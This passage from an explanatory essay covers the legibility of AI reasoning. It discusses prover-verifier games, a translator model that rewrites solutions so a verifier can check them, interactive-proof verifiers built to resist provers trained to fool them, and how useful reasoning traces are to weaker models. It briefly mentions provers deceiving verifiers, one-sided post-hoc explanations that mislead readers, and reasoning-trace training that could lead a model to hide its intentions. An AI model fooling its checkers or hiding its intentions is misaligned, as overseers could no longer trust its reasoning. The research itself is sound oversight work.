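Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and having a second rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this with a small model on similar mathematics problems. They trained a solver for correctness, then trained a "translator" to keep the solver's answers but rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them.

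| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, and Kim and Lee say its solutions generally became shorter and better structured over the rounds. The ordinary game did far worse in their study than in the original, perhaps because their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, as they acknowledge.

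They did not test the solutions on people. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and its rewritten solution is a kind of post-hoc explanation. If the verifier's training does not carry over to human readers, the translator may produce the one-sided explanations that led people in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

Some researchers run the check when the model is in use instead of relying on training alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes work by Amit and colleagues (2025) in which a fixed verifier, specified by hand, questions the model about each answer. The verifier has to reject wrong answers from any prover, including one trained to fool it. This requirement is stronger than resisting the attacks that arose in training, but someone first has to write a procedure for checking that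 kind of answer.

### Short answers and full ones

Making reasoning shorter does not necessarily make it easier to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether two weak models could finish a problem when given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning trace. They used about 84,000 traces from 12 models and cut each trace off at many points.

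Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens, but they ranked seventh for how much they helped. OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest, averaging 5,716 tokens, and they ranked second. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote fairly concise traces, which ranked 11th. A strong model may skip steps that a weaker one needs.

However, more accurate models tended only weakly to write less helpful traces (the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate model, and its traces helped the most. Finishing a correct solution is also a different task from finding an error in a faulty one. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that traces that help weak models continue a solution also help them verify mathematics and logic, but less so for factual questions. A program will also read all of a 5,000-token trace, whereas a person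 may stop partway.

Suppose the household has time to check ten steps. A three-step version of the solar answer leaves out seven of the ten steps it depends on. A 40-step version, most of it repetition, includes all ten, but a reader who checks ten steps at random will reach only two or three of those that matter. For that reader, the two versions are about equally bad. A reader who knows what to look for would do better with the long version, because it includes the price and the short one doesn't.

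Developers' guidelines can state this trade-off but can't settle it for every answer. OpenAI's Model Spec is its "formal framework for model behavior", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The first version, from 2024, included a default headed "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", as recorded in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A three-step solar answer might count as efficient and a ten-step one as thorough, so the heading alone doesn't determine which the model should write.

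Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the reasoning trace itself to be readable could also limit the model's accuracy and make it more likely to hide its intentions. Training only the final answer avoids these risks, though the answer may then show less about how the model reached it.

Which steps the answer includes matters more to the household than how many it includes. A flat penalty on length treats all words alike, so the model could reduce the penalty as much by omitting the 40-cent price as by omitting the multiplication that turns ten 400-watt panels into 4 kilowatts. The household can redo the multiplication without help, but it can't question the price if the answer leaves it out.
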